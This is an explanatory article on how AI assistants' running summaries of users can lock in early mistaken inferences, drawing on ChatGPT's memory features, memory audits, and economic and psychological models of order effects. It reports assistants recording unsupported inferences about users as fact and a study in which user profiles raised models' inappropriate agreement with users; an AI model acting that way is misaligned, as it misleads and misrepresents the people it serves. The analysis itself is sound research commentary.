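# Path dependence and lock-in when AI systems revise running summaries of a person

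## How an assistant keeps a running summary of a person

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, retain nothing from one conversation to the next. They work from the text they are given, which consists of the user's latest message, the conversation so far, and whatever the company running the assistant adds. Many companies now add notes about the user, so that people do not have to introduce themselves in every chat. These notes can be a running summary, a short description of the person that a model rewrites using the previous version and the newest messages. The model call that rewrites the summary is called the updater.

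Suppose a statistician preparing an introductory class asks an assistant to explain p-values as it would to someone who has never taken a maths course, without mentioning the class. The updater writes "novice in statistics" in her running summary. Over the next few months, she asks about mixed models and gets help checking a proof. Anyone who read all her messages together would see that she is not a novice. Whether the updater removes the entry depends on how it treats existing conclusions.

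Opinions differ on how much path dependence matters here. One view is that early mistakes may become difficult to correct. Another is that keeping earlier conclusions may usually be right, even if it occasionally preserves an error. A third is that entries a model invents, loses or gradually distorts may do more harm.

### The update loop

Each update follows the same pattern, under a limit on length:

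new summary = updater(old summary, new messages)

Write U for the updater, S₀ for the empty starting summary, and M₁, M₂ and M₃ for the messages of three successive conversations. The calls then nest:

S₃ = U(U(U(S₀, M₁), M₂), M₃)

The updater reads M₁ only once, in the innermost call. When it writes S₃, it has only S₂ and M₃, so it cannot recover anything in M₁ that the earlier summaries left out. The statistician's request was in M₁, but the summary keeps only the phrase "novice in statistics" from it. That phrase doesn't show whether she described herself that way or a model guessed.

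The main reason to update a summary this way is to save computation. Xuan, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *UserGPT Technical Report*, a paper from the Chinese company Alibaba, estimate that when a model rereads years of history to take in one more day of activity, over 99% of the computation is redundant. Their model compresses an average of about 15,000 tokens of history (a token is a word or part of one) into 1,200. As a future direction, they propose updating that text with the formula above, immediately when something important changes, such as a shipping address, and otherwise on a schedule. They also argue that a full reread can bury recent changes under old data.

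Three papers include prompts for updating a summary, and none of the prompts includes the older messages. In *MaxIM* (2026), a method for training models to summarize text as it arrives, the prompt contains the previous summary, the newest chunk of text and a token limit. One version tracks a chat user's state of mind and tells the model to use hedged wording such as "possibly confused". In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalization with human participants, the model received the past summary and the most recent transcript from the second session on, and was told to integrate them. *PersonaVLM* (2026) has firmer rules. New facts about name, occupation or residence overwrite old ones, and the model must ignore one-off plans and not invent anything. It is unclear whether these rules allow a guess about someone's skill, which in a sense comes from the input, though the user never stated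 it.

The length limit can also lead an updater to drop uncertainty. To fit years of conversation onto a page, it may shorten the accurate note "Asked for beginner-level explanations of p-values, purpose unknown" to "Novice in statistics," which saves five words but omits the doubt about why the person asked.

The summary also affects the conversations that later feed it. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a closed loop in which the stored picture of a user shapes what the assistant does, and the user's reactions then refine the picture. In an example from Xuan and colleagues, an assistant asked about black holes could give a physicist a dense technical answer and give a reader of popular science the image of a "cosmic drain". With "novice" in her summary, the statistician gets a similarly simplified answer, and her next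 messages are replies to it.

### Lists, searches and full rereading

The simplest alternative to a running summary is a list of separate facts, which a model edits item by item. *Generation-Based and Emotion-Reflected Memory Update* (2026) prompts a model to compare each stored sentence with each new one. The model drops a new sentence that repeats an old one, deletes an old sentence that a new one contradicts, keeps both when they are unrelated, and deletes both when neither is still true or worth keeping. Sentences that the new material does not affect stay word for word, so rewriting cannot distort them. However, a mistaken sentence also stays until something contradicts it. A question about mixed models may suggest that a person is not a "novice in statistics", but it does not strictly contradict that description.

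An assistant can also search old conversations when it needs them to answer a question. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) first guessed that ChatGPT did this, then concluded that it did not. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, did work this way when Willison examined it later in 2025. It had one tool for searching past conversations and another for fetching recent ones, and the user could see each call. Such a search shows the model the statistician's own words again, if it finds the right ones.

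The most thorough method is for the model to read the full history every time. Earlier conclusions then can't influence how it reads the messages, but this method has the drawback that Xuan and colleagues object to. A rebuild applies the same method only occasionally, with a model writing a new summary from the original messages without seeing the old one.

### ChatGPT's memory, 2024 to 2026

ChatGPT's memory began as a list of short saved memories. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) says that users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or ChatGPT could pick up details by itself. Users could read and delete each memory. In April 2025 OpenAI added a second source of memory, "insights" that ChatGPT gathers from past chats.

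Drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, Willison concluded that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of earlier conversations, updated it often and inserted it into every new chat. Willison got ChatGPT to print this summary. One entry read "User is an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans", and Willison objected that he had other interests too. The stored details also affected unrelated requests. When Willison asked for a picture of a dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT added a sign for Half Moon Bay, the Californian town named in the summary. Willison still thought the model's choices of what to keep were fairly good.

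ChatGPT's current memory system dates from June 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *Dreaming*, is named after the background process that goes through many conversations and writes ChatGPT's memory from them. The first version of this process produced the 2025 profile alongside the saved list. Users of the new version see continuous prose, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes as sorted under headings such as work, hobbies and travel.

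OpenAI's main complaint about the old list was that its entries went stale. A user who had once asked for dinner in Singapore could still get Singapore restaurants after going home. The new process is meant to turn "You're going to Singapore in July" into a statement about a past trip once July is over. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026, and its score for staying current rose from 52.2% to 75.1% in 2026. Its score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. These gains are large, but they are on problems other than the statistician's, since a model can recall "novice in statistics" perfectly even if the description is wrong.

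It is also unclear how closely ChatGPT follows the update loop, because the announcement does not specify whether the background process reads its own previous summary, the original chats or both. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes a summary that the system "continually updates", which sounds like the loop. But according to the same page, a user who turns memory off and on again may find new entries drawn from old chats, so the system can still access the originals. If the process regularly rereads them, an early mistake is less likely to survive.

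Users can type a correction into the summary or highlight a passage to correct. They can also choose "Don't mention this again", which makes references to a topic rarer but leaves the source in place. A "Sources" list under some answers shows chats or files that contributed, though not necessarily all of them. OpenAI calls the summary a high-level view that may omit details. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five commercial assistants with invented personas and found that the memory users can see shows about 20% less than the assistants store.

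Some users want the list of saved memories back. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Deltarune objected that a summary that includes inferences cannot keep exceptions and priorities as reliably as separate entries. Another user in the thread feared that detailed business records would shrink to "the user works in jewelry". Someone signing as "Mark G." replied that OpenAI did not intend the summary as a replacement. The help page nonetheless describes the list as "legacy", a setting that users can switch back to where available.

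### What audits of stored memories found

Outside researchers have studied ChatGPT's saved list more closely than any later form of its memory, because data exports used to include the list. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memories from the exports of 80 volunteers, mostly in Europe and the United States. They searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember" or "save", and found a request in only 4% of cases; ChatGPT had written the rest unasked. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, which describes saved memories as details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to keep.

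Two further analyses also found that most memories are automatic. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found signs of a request in 0.6% of 12,112 memories from 766 users. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, put the automatic share at 95.36% of 7,051 memory logs, also from 766 users. Their volunteers came from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, apparently the same pool as Garimella's, so the two results are probably not independent. Automatic entries dominate however one detects a request, though their exact share depends on the method.

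The number of entries that go beyond what the user said matters more for mistaken inference. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate each ChatGPT memory against the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 of these ratings and agreed with about 94% of them. Some entries were rated too low because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o could not see. Others did go beyond what the user said. For example, one person asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana."

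The 77% may still be too high for our purpose. In that comparison the judge saw the user's earlier memories as well as the messages, so an entry that repeated an earlier mistake could pass as well supported. Dash and colleagues suspect that old memories influence new ones. On average, 63% of the words in a memory also appeared in the user's messages from the same conversation, and the figure rose to 84% when they also counted words from earlier memories, including those from past conversations. This rise is only a hint that memories build on one another, because part of it could come from having more text to match against.

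Just over half of the participants had at least one entry about what they knew, such as a note that the user "did not know what a Gantt chart was" and had since learned. That wording is careful because it records an event whose date could be checked. "Novice in project management" would have repeated the statistician's error. Zaman and Hoque saw a similar change in health entries, where a question about a passing symptom became a lasting condition after the words that tied it to a particular time were lost. They give examples but no rate. Garimella had a model label memories as stated or inferred, but did not publish the proportion of each.

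All of this concerns the old list. As far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, current exports no longer contain the memory entries, so nobody can audit the 2026 summary in the same way.

### Path dependence, lock-in and other errors

Suppose the statistician's skill stays the same throughout. The order of her messages should then make no difference to the final summary. Say a request for a beginner's explanation is three times as likely to come from a novice as from an expert, and a competent question about mixed models is thirty times as likely to come from an expert as from a novice. Starting from even odds, the two messages together make the odds ten to one that she is an expert (1 × 1/3 × 30 = 10). Multiplying in either order gives the same result, as long as neither message changes what the other indicates. Path dependence occurs when the same evidence about a stable trait produces different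 summaries in different orders, such as "novice" after one order and "expert" after the other.

When facts about a person change, the order of the changes should affect the summary. Someone who moves from Lisbon to Oslo should have a different summary from someone who moves from Oslo to Lisbon. An entry is outdated if it was true when the updater wrote it but has since become false. If the statistician had really been a beginner when she first wrote, and had since taken a degree, "novice" would be outdated, but it would have been correct when the updater wrote it.

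Lock-in is narrower than path dependence. It occurs when a mistaken entry stays in the summary despite later evidence that would have prevented the entry if it had come first. This contrary evidence includes any later message that counts against the entry, whether or not it openly denies it. The statistician's questions about mixed models count against "novice" even if she never writes "I am not a novice". An updater that always trusted the latest message would be badly path dependent but would not lock in any entry. If the updater writes "novice" even when the advanced questions come first, the error is over-inference, which means writing a claim about a person that the evidence does not support.

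Recording that a user is a novice because she asked for simple explanations is an over-inference, since plenty of other people ask for them. If she later mentions that she is preparing an introductory class, the entry loses its support. The updater should then retract it, which means removing it without recording that she is an expert, because preparing an introductory class does not by itself make someone an expert. To retract entries well, an updater needs provenance, a record of which messages each entry rests on and whether the user stated it or a model inferred it.

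Drift is a gradual change in a summary's meaning through repeated rewriting, without new evidence for the change. It can happen even when the first reading was correct. An accurate note that the person "asked for beginner-level explanations" might become "prefers simple explanations" in the next version, then "new to statistics", then "struggles with quantitative material", even though every message in between was about something else.

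## The case that early mistakes harden

In its strongest form, this view does not depend on a careless updater. It describes a chain of ordinary steps, which in the statistician's case would run as follows:

1. The updater reads her request for a beginner's explanation, which could have several reasons, as a sign that she is a beginner.
2. To save space, it writes "novice in statistics" with no "perhaps".
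3. Her original message drops out of view.
4. When she asks about mixed models, the updater takes the question for a novice's attempt at something hard.
5. The assistant gives her simplified answers and she replies to them, so her new messages look more like a novice's.

Those messages then go to the updater, and the cycle repeats. Each step has some support, though much of it comes from economic theory or experiments on other tasks.

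### How a guess becomes a firm entry

In *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) imagine an agent trying to learn whether the world is in state A or state B. Clear signals point to the true state two times out of three. Other signals are ambiguous and carry no information. The agent reads each ambiguous signal as support for whichever state currently looks likelier, and remembers only that reading.

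In their example, two agents receive the same twelve signals. Three clearly favour A, two clearly favour B, five are ambiguous and two are blank. An agent who starts 75% confident in A remembers eight signals for A and two for B, and ends with odds of 192 to 1 for A. An agent who starts 25% confident in A remembers three for A and seven for B, and ends with odds of 48 to 1 for B. If both had ignored the ambiguous signals, they would have ended much closer together, at 6 to 1 for A and 3 to 2 for B.

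An updater that stores "novice" in place of the request behaves like the agents in Fryer and colleagues' model, who store their interpretation of a signal instead of the signal itself. Fryer and colleagues point out that the agents do this because they have to act on each signal at once, much as an assistant has to choose a level for today's answer. The damage depends on how vague the evidence is. In a version of the model with continuous signals, beliefs always end up leaning towards the starting belief and the early signals, but less so when the signals are more accurate. By that logic, a wrong home address should be easier to correct than a wrong impression of someone's skill.

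Memory software can also record uncertain claims as fact. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) fed two memory tools, mem0 and LangMem, a casual remark that a fictional employee called Alice had won a promotion. For all five phrasings Kwon tried, both tools stored a flat statement that Alice was an administrator. In a separate test, five models decided on access requests using a note about Alice, who had only viewing rights. Given the note "Alice's clearance is admin", every model wrongly granted 81% of the requests. Given "Alice is probably an admin", two Claude models granted none and the other three granted between 24% and 40%.

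These scenarios are artificial, and they concern permissions rather than personal traits. One result also counts against the hardening view. When a later message in the same session reported that Alice had lost her access, both tools corrected their records and the agent made no wrongful grants. The agent did make errors when that news never reached the tools, on 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Those errors don't show resistance to correction, because the tools had received no evidence that Alice's entry was outdated.

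Losing the original messages can also leave a model unable to correct a mistake. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), Kwon led models into mistakes and tested whether they could recover. One problem involved 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, with a false claim that the pens came to $27, which makes the total $55 instead of $46. The model carried forward either a note of the total or, within the same length limit, the prices. A later message then pointed out where the mistake lay without giving the answer. Models could usually redo the sum from the prices but not from the total alone, where a frontier model did no better than a small one. Half of the eight models confidently gave the wrong total, while those from OpenAI and Anthropic declined to answer.

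An error in a personal summary is easier to correct than an error in a sum. The updater can delete "novice" without calculating a replacement, and the statistician's question about mixed models is itself evidence of her expertise. But if she objects only that the summary has her background wrong, the updater cannot check which conclusion was based on a guess.

### Reading new messages through the old entry

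An updater's instructions can require it to discount contrary evidence. In a pilot experiment in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a model revised a structured profile over eight rounds under the rule "Do not remove earlier entries unless the new message directly contradicts them." The researchers chose this wording to imitate the tendency of deployed memory systems to keep entries, and they warn that it favours accumulation by design. Under such a rule, most of the statistician's questions would not remove "novice" from the profile.

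Misreading evidence can do more harm than ignoring it. In *First Impressions Matter*, Rabin and Schrag (1999) model an agent who starts undecided between two hypotheses and receives an endless series of signals. Whenever a signal contradicts the hypothesis the agent currently favours, the agent has some chance of mistaking it for support. The agent is unaware of this and otherwise reasons perfectly. If the bias is strong enough, or the signals weak enough, the agent may become almost certain of the false hypothesis, however much evidence arrives.

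Suppose 60% of signals favour the truth, but the agent currently believes the opposite. If it misreads a quarter of the signals that contradict its belief, 15% of all signals move to the wrong side, and it perceives 55% support for the false hypothesis. More evidence then tends to strengthen the mistake. With these signals, this happens when the agent misreads more than one in six of those that contradict its belief. The agent's best guess is still right most of the time, so under this model only some first impressions will harden into errors.

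Language models show a related tendency when they reason. Someone who is rationally 70% sure of a claim should expect to be 70% sure, on average, after the next piece of evidence, because anyone who expects to become surer should be surer already. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this principle into a test. They had a second model rate how strongly a model believed a claim at the start and end of its reasoning, then fitted this line:

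change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief

For a rational reasoner, β₁ is zero. A positive β₁ means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean. He et al. found this pattern across many models, in forecasting, in contested questions from an online debate forum and in decisions on academic papers. On questions with known answers, this pattern was associated with lower accuracy. However, the test covers a single stretch of reasoning, and a summary that a model rewrites over months might behave differently.

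### The same six messages in two orders

An invented example shows how firm wording and biased reading combine. Suppose the statistician sends six messages. Two ask for simple explanations, and each is three times as likely to come from a novice as from an expert. The other four are moderately technical, and each is three times as likely to come from an expert. Starting from even odds, exact updating gives odds of 3⁴ ÷ 3² = 9 to 1 that she is an expert, whatever order the messages arrive in.

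This version of the example adds two distortions. After the first batch of messages, the updater writes its conclusion without expressing any uncertainty, and at the next update it treats that wording as odds of 99 to 1. From then on, it counts each opposing message as 1.5 to 1 evidence instead of 3 to 1.

If the simple requests come first, the odds reach 9 to 1 for novice, which the summary rounds to 99 to 1. The four technical questions then divide the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5, leaving them near 20 to 1 for novice. If the technical questions come first, the odds reach 81 to 1 for expert, which the summary also rounds to 99 to 1. The two simple requests then divide the odds by 1.5², or 2.25, leaving them at 44 to 1 for expert.

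| How the updater treats the messages | Simple requests first | Technical questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Exact updating | 9 to 1 for expert | 9 to 1 for expert |
| Rounding only | 1.2 to 1 for novice | 11 to 1 for expert |
| Biased reading only | 1.8 to 1 for novice | 36 to 1 for expert |
| Both | 20 to 1 for novice | 44 to 1 for expert |

When the simple requests come first, either distortion alone narrowly tips the result to novice. Rounding multiplies the odds for novice by 11. Biased reading multiplies them by 16, because it halves the force of each of the four technical questions. Together they multiply the odds by 176, which turns 9 to 1 for expert into almost 20 to 1 for novice.

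Even so, the error in this example is temporary, since eight more technical questions would make "expert" the likelier reading again. A lasting error requires the updater to round again at every update. Suppose the statistician asks one technical question per conversation. The first lowers the odds that she is a novice from 99:1 to 66:1, but the updater still writes "novice in statistics", and the next conversation starts from 99:1 again. She could ask a hundred such questions over a year without removing the entry, because their effects never add up. Removing it would take a single conversation whose evidence the updater reads as stronger than 99:1. An updater that wrote "possibly a novice" after the first technical question could avoid this error.

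### When the assistant's answers shape the evidence

So far the statistician has sent the same messages whatever her summary contains, but the assistant's answers can also change what she writes next. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, found that adding a profile that matched the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points at the start of a conversation. The increase was 3.87 points after 32,000 tokens of analytical conversation, and 1.82 points after the same amount of conversation that fitted the profile. The profile mattered less as the conversation grew, but an assistant that inserts a summary into every new chat starts each one when the profile has the most influence.

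A mistake of this kind may also be hard to notice. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) discuss robots that adapt to individual people. If a robot keeps simplifying tasks for someone, the person may adapt and behave as the robot's model predicts. The model then becomes more accurate and more confident, so the mistake looks like success by the system's own measures. The same could happen to an assistant if its developers judged summaries by how well they predict the user's next message. A summary that called the statistician a novice would predict her replies to simplified answers quite well, and the score would not reflect the harder questions she never asked. Andriella and colleagues make a conceptual argument, without measurements, and recommend outside audits to check whether the model represents the person accurately and still allows for varied behaviour.

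The standard economic model of path dependence, the Pólya urn, shows how evidence can confirm itself. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The chance of drawing red rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if the first ball is red, and to 3/4 if the second is too. The share of red balls eventually settles, but before the first draw, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Early draws influence the result most.

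Economists use this kind of reasoning to explain how historical accidents can decide which product dominates a market. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) applied it to keyboard layout. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) applied it to technologies that become more attractive as more people adopt them. In Arthur's model, once one technology is far enough ahead, even people who naturally prefer its rival choose the leader.

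In the statistician's case, red balls could stand for simple exchanges and blue balls for technical ones, with each simple answer making another simple question more likely. Unlike an urn, which has no correct mix of colours, she has a real level of skill, and some of her questions will come from her work regardless of how the assistant last answered her. We can model this by taking a fixed share of draws from outside the urn, in a mix that reflects what she really needs. With a loop of this strength, the urn will eventually approach her mix however small that share is, though perhaps very slowly. If one message in ten comes from outside, a tenfold increase in the total number of messages closes only about a fifth of the remaining gap on average. If half do, it closes about two-thirds.

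Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, describe a stronger trap using a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The player draws a random guess about each machine from their current beliefs and picks the machine with the highest guess. An unbiased player gradually learns to favour the best machine this way. A biased player registers every win correctly but sometimes mistakes a loss for a win, and is more likely to do so the better their opinion of the machine.

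Biechy and colleagues prove that a player who is not too optimistic about the other machines has some chance of playing an inferior machine forever. Each imagined win improves the player's opinion of that machine, which makes the player less likely to notice the next loss or try something else. The chance of doing either can shrink so quickly that the player never escapes. In a simulation with two machines that paid out 30% and 70% of the time, the player got stuck on the worse one in 78.7% of runs under one set of starting beliefs, close to the predicted 79.0%. In another simulation, with four machines, the biased player's shortfall from the best possible result over 1,000 rounds was 17 times that of an unbiased player.

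The biased party in this model is a human user, and the AI system only observes the user's choices. Applying the result to an updater is therefore an analogy, with "novice" in place of the inferior machine. The analogy is loose because the player learns nothing about machines they leave alone, while the statistician can ask a technical question at any time. The proof also assumes that misreading becomes almost certain as confidence grows, which may not hold for an updater. Another theorem in the paper, about the difficulty of detecting a biased user from their choices alone, concerns a fixed misperception that does not depend on belief, so it does not further support the hardening view.

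### Habits in real chat logs

In real use, people's messages do become more uniform. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 139,535 chat sessions from 7,955 users between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated the task in each session's opening message from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you". Among the 2,032 most regular users, new kinds of task kept appearing at a steady rate of about two for every three sessions. New kinds of wording soon became rare, and after about five sessions the average user had settled on two to four kinds. When the researchers shuffled each person's sessions, this convergence largely disappeared, so it was not just a result of having more messages to compare. Different users did not converge on the same wording.

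People's early wording also correlated with their later wording. People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of their later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Across 13 such expressions, people who used one early were 5.7 to 49.4 times as likely to use it later. For an arbitrary letter or a comma, the ratio was only a little over 2. People whose first few messages were more varied also kept using the service longer.

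None of this shows that a running summary narrowed anyone's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues state that they cannot draw causal conclusions from their logs, and they describe no stored summary in the service they studied. If wording settles without a summary, the same pattern in an assistant that keeps one would not show that the summary caused it. Habit is an obvious alternative explanation, since polite people write "please" both early and late. The researchers tried to account for habit with a regression that gives each user a personal baseline, and still found large associations (odds ratios from 13 to 242). But each person either used an expression early or did not, so the regression still compares different people and cannot cleanly separate the effect of early use from a lasting habit.

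Habits can make a mistaken entry look better supported than it is. One user in the logs added "simple words only" and a word limit to three quite different requests, about customer service, a story and a long article. If an updater treated each request as independent evidence that favored "novice" by 3 to 1, the three together would favor it by 27 to 1, even though three uses of a habit may reveal little more than one. Habits can change, though. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording changed about as much as it typically does when people first explore a chatbot.

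### What the view has to prove

A wrong entry that stays in a summary for a long time does not prove that early mistakes harden. The entry may be outdated, the updater may have written it regardless of message order, or no contrary evidence may have arrived. To rule out these explanations, researchers need to test a stable trait by feeding the updater the same messages in different orders. If early mistakes do harden, "novice" should remain only when the simple requests come first.

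Lock-in also requires that the old summary is what keeps the error in place. If it is, a summary rebuilt from the same messages should omit the "novice" entry that the updater keeps. If the rebuilt summary contains the entry too, the model is over-inferring from the messages themselves. Researchers would then need to find out whether the excess confidence comes from flat wording, from early posterior collapse, in which a model becomes nearly certain after very little evidence, or from something else.

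A fixed set of messages cannot test whether the assistant's answers change the evidence, because the user has to be free to react. The test needs similar users talking to assistants that differ only in the disputed entry, and a way to separate the effect of the stored memory from the effect of the users' replies. Whether an early mistake lasts depends heavily on how often people send messages that the assistant's earlier answers didn't influence. If the statistician regularly brings in problems from her own work, "novice" can last only if the updater keeps discounting them or returns to near certainty after each one.

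## What human first impressions predict

Since the 1940s, psychologists have run the kind of experiment needed to test the hardening view, giving people the same evidence about someone in different orders. They have found both primacy, where early evidence has extra influence, and recency, where late evidence does. People who revise their judgement after every new item, as an updater does, often show recency.

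### The same traits in two orders

In *Forming impressions of personality* (1946), the social psychologist Solomon Asch read six traits to 34 people: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. Another 24 people heard the same list backwards. When the list began with "intelligent", most people described an able person with some faults, but when it began with "envious", most described someone whose difficulties held back their abilities. The middle traits, "impulsive" and "critical", tended to sound like strengths after "intelligent" and like weaknesses after "envious".

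When 24 more people heard the list in both orders, only 14 reported that their impression had changed. Some of the other ten had waited for the whole list before making up their minds.

Asch concluded that the first traits set a direction, and that people change the meaning of later traits to fit it. In another of his experiments, people gave synonyms for "strong". They offered words such as "fearless" and "helpful" when it followed "kind, wise, honest", and "ruthless" and "overbearing" when it followed "cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous".

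A less famous experiment in the same paper more closely resembles updating a summary. Asch read the first three traits to 52 people as a description of one person and the last three as a description of another. They wrote a sketch after each list and then learned that both lists described the same person. Of the 52, 32 found it difficult to form a single impression, compared with 9 of 24 people who had heard all six traits together. When asked how they had done it, 33 of the 52 said they had formed a new impression instead of combining the two they already had. They could start again because they knew the original traits, whereas an AI system that has only the old summary must work from that.

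### Changed meaning or lower weight

Norman Anderson, a psychologist who built mathematical models of judgement, offered a simpler explanation. In his account traits keep their meaning, but later ones count for less because listeners pay less attention to them. The impression is a weighted average:

impression = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is how favourable a trait is by itself and w is its weight. The full model also includes a weight for what the listener thought beforehand. In the usual version, as Birnbaum (1972) explains, each trait's effect is independent of the traits around it, which Asch denied.

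Suppose Asch's six traits score 9, 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1 out of ten. With equal weights, they average 5 in either order. If the weights fall steadily from 6 for the first trait to 1 for the last, the average is 6.3 with "intelligent" first and 3.7 with "envious" first. Falling weights can produce a large order effect even if the meaning of each trait stays the same.

Anderson and Hubert (1963) found support for the idea that fading attention causes primacy. When they warned listeners that they would also have to recall the traits, primacy disappeared. *Number averaging behavior* (1970) reports that primacy also appears when people average a series of numbers, where an earlier 3 is unlikely to change the meaning of a later 7.

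The two accounts predict different outcomes for the statistician. If later messages only carry less weight, each technical question still counts towards "expert", and enough of them should remove "novice" unless the weights shrink very fast. For example, if each message counts half as much as the one before, all the later ones together never quite match the first. If the "novice" entry instead changes how the system interprets later messages, more questions may only strengthen the mistake, as in Rabin and Schrag's model.

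Later studies found that primacy depends on the material. Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, tested whether people rate someone "fun, witty, and vicious" more favourably than someone "vicious, witty, and fun" because they expect speakers to put the most important thing first. *Forming impressions of personality*, in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a mixed outcome, with a small primacy effect and no evidence for that explanation. *Matters Order* (2019) reports strong primacy across three experiments with nearly 900 people, but for implicit evaluations, which researchers infer from quick reactions instead of asking for an opinion.

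The primacy effect disappeared when people watched behaviour instead of hearing adjectives. In *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020), 1,395 people judged films of 200 others in ten situations. Their overall impressions were more closely related to their judgements of the later situations than of the earlier ones. According to the paper, early information may still affect how people treat someone, and so what happens between them next. Similarly, an assistant that simplifies its answers because of an early impression may affect what the user writes next. The messages an updater reads are more like filmed behaviour than a list of adjectives, but the summary it carries forward is often close to such a list.

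### Anchoring, perseverance and expectation

Numerical anchoring is a different effect, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, even if it is irrelevant. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Asch's listeners, by contrast, had good reason to use every trait they heard.

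Psychologists still disagree about what causes anchoring. People may start from the anchor and adjust too little, or the anchor may bring to mind facts that fit it. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) favours the second explanation, because it found that an anchor affects beliefs about the specific thing people considered with it, and that the effect persists. In a running summary, even an accurate note could act as an anchor. For example, "budget of $200" from a search for headphones could lower the assistant's guess about what the user would pay for a laptop.

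Belief perseverance means keeping a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. They told some that they had got 24 of 25 right and others that they had got only 10, then revealed that they had decided the scores in advance. People given high scores still rated their ability higher than people given low ones. Observers who had watched the test and the explanation also kept their impressions of the person taking it. When the researchers discussed perseverance itself with the participants, the participants' mistaken views of themselves generally disappeared.

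This experiment did not test path dependence, because it did not vary the order of evidence. The equivalent error in a summary is failing to retract an entry, such as keeping "novice" after the statistician mentions that she is preparing an introductory class. Perseverance may occur because people invent reasons for the score and still believe those reasons after the score is discredited. Similarly, if an updater added "needs worked examples" because of "novice", deleting only "novice" leaves an entry that still suggests she is one.

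An expectation can also affect how people read ambiguous evidence. Darley and Gross (1983), in *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, showed students a film of a schoolgirl called Hannah in surroundings that suggested either a wealthy or a poor family. Students who saw only this film rated her ability close to her school grade, whichever surroundings they saw. Others also watched her take a test, on which she performed inconsistently. In this group, students who had seen the wealthy surroundings rated her above her grade, those who had seen the poor ones rated her below it, and both cited the test as evidence.

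This is the closest human parallel to an updater interpreting an ambiguous message in light of the word "novice", but the result is uncertain because Baron, Albright and Malloy (1995) tried to replicate it and did not find the same pattern. Weaker hints seem to have almost no effect. *Registered Replication Report* repeated a 1979 experiment in which people worked on sentences before reading about a man whose behaviour was ambiguous. Those who saw mostly hostile sentences rated him 0.08 scale points more hostile than those who saw few hostile ones. But a summary entry is a direct claim about the person, so it may have more influence than sentences about nobody in particular.

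### Judging after every item

Hogarth and Einhorn's *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992) tries to explain why some experiments find primacy and others recency. In their belief-adjustment model, each new item moves the current belief up or down:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

Sₖ is the strength of the belief after item k, from 0 to 1. The strength of the new item is s(xₖ), and R is the point of comparison. When people judge whether an item counts for or against a claim, R is 0 and s runs from −1 to 1. The weight wₖ is α × Sₖ₋₁ for unfavourable evidence and β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁) for favourable evidence, where α and β measure the person's sensitivity to each kind. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* explains that a strong belief therefore loses more from unfavourable evidence, and gains less from favourable evidence, than a weak one.

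Suppose the belief that the statistician is a novice starts at 0.5, with α and β both 1, and that a simple request has strength +0.6 and a technical question −0.6. The final belief then leans toward what the last message suggests. If the simple request comes first, the belief rises to 0.8 and then falls to 0.32. If the technical question comes first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68.

Someone who judges only at the end tends to start from the first item and make one adjustment for all the rest, which favours the first. If the material is too complex to hold in mind, people go back to adjusting item by item. In a long series they become less responsive to new items. For mixed evidence, the model predicts:

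| Evidence | Judging after every item | Judging once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long series | Shift towards primacy | Shift towards primacy |

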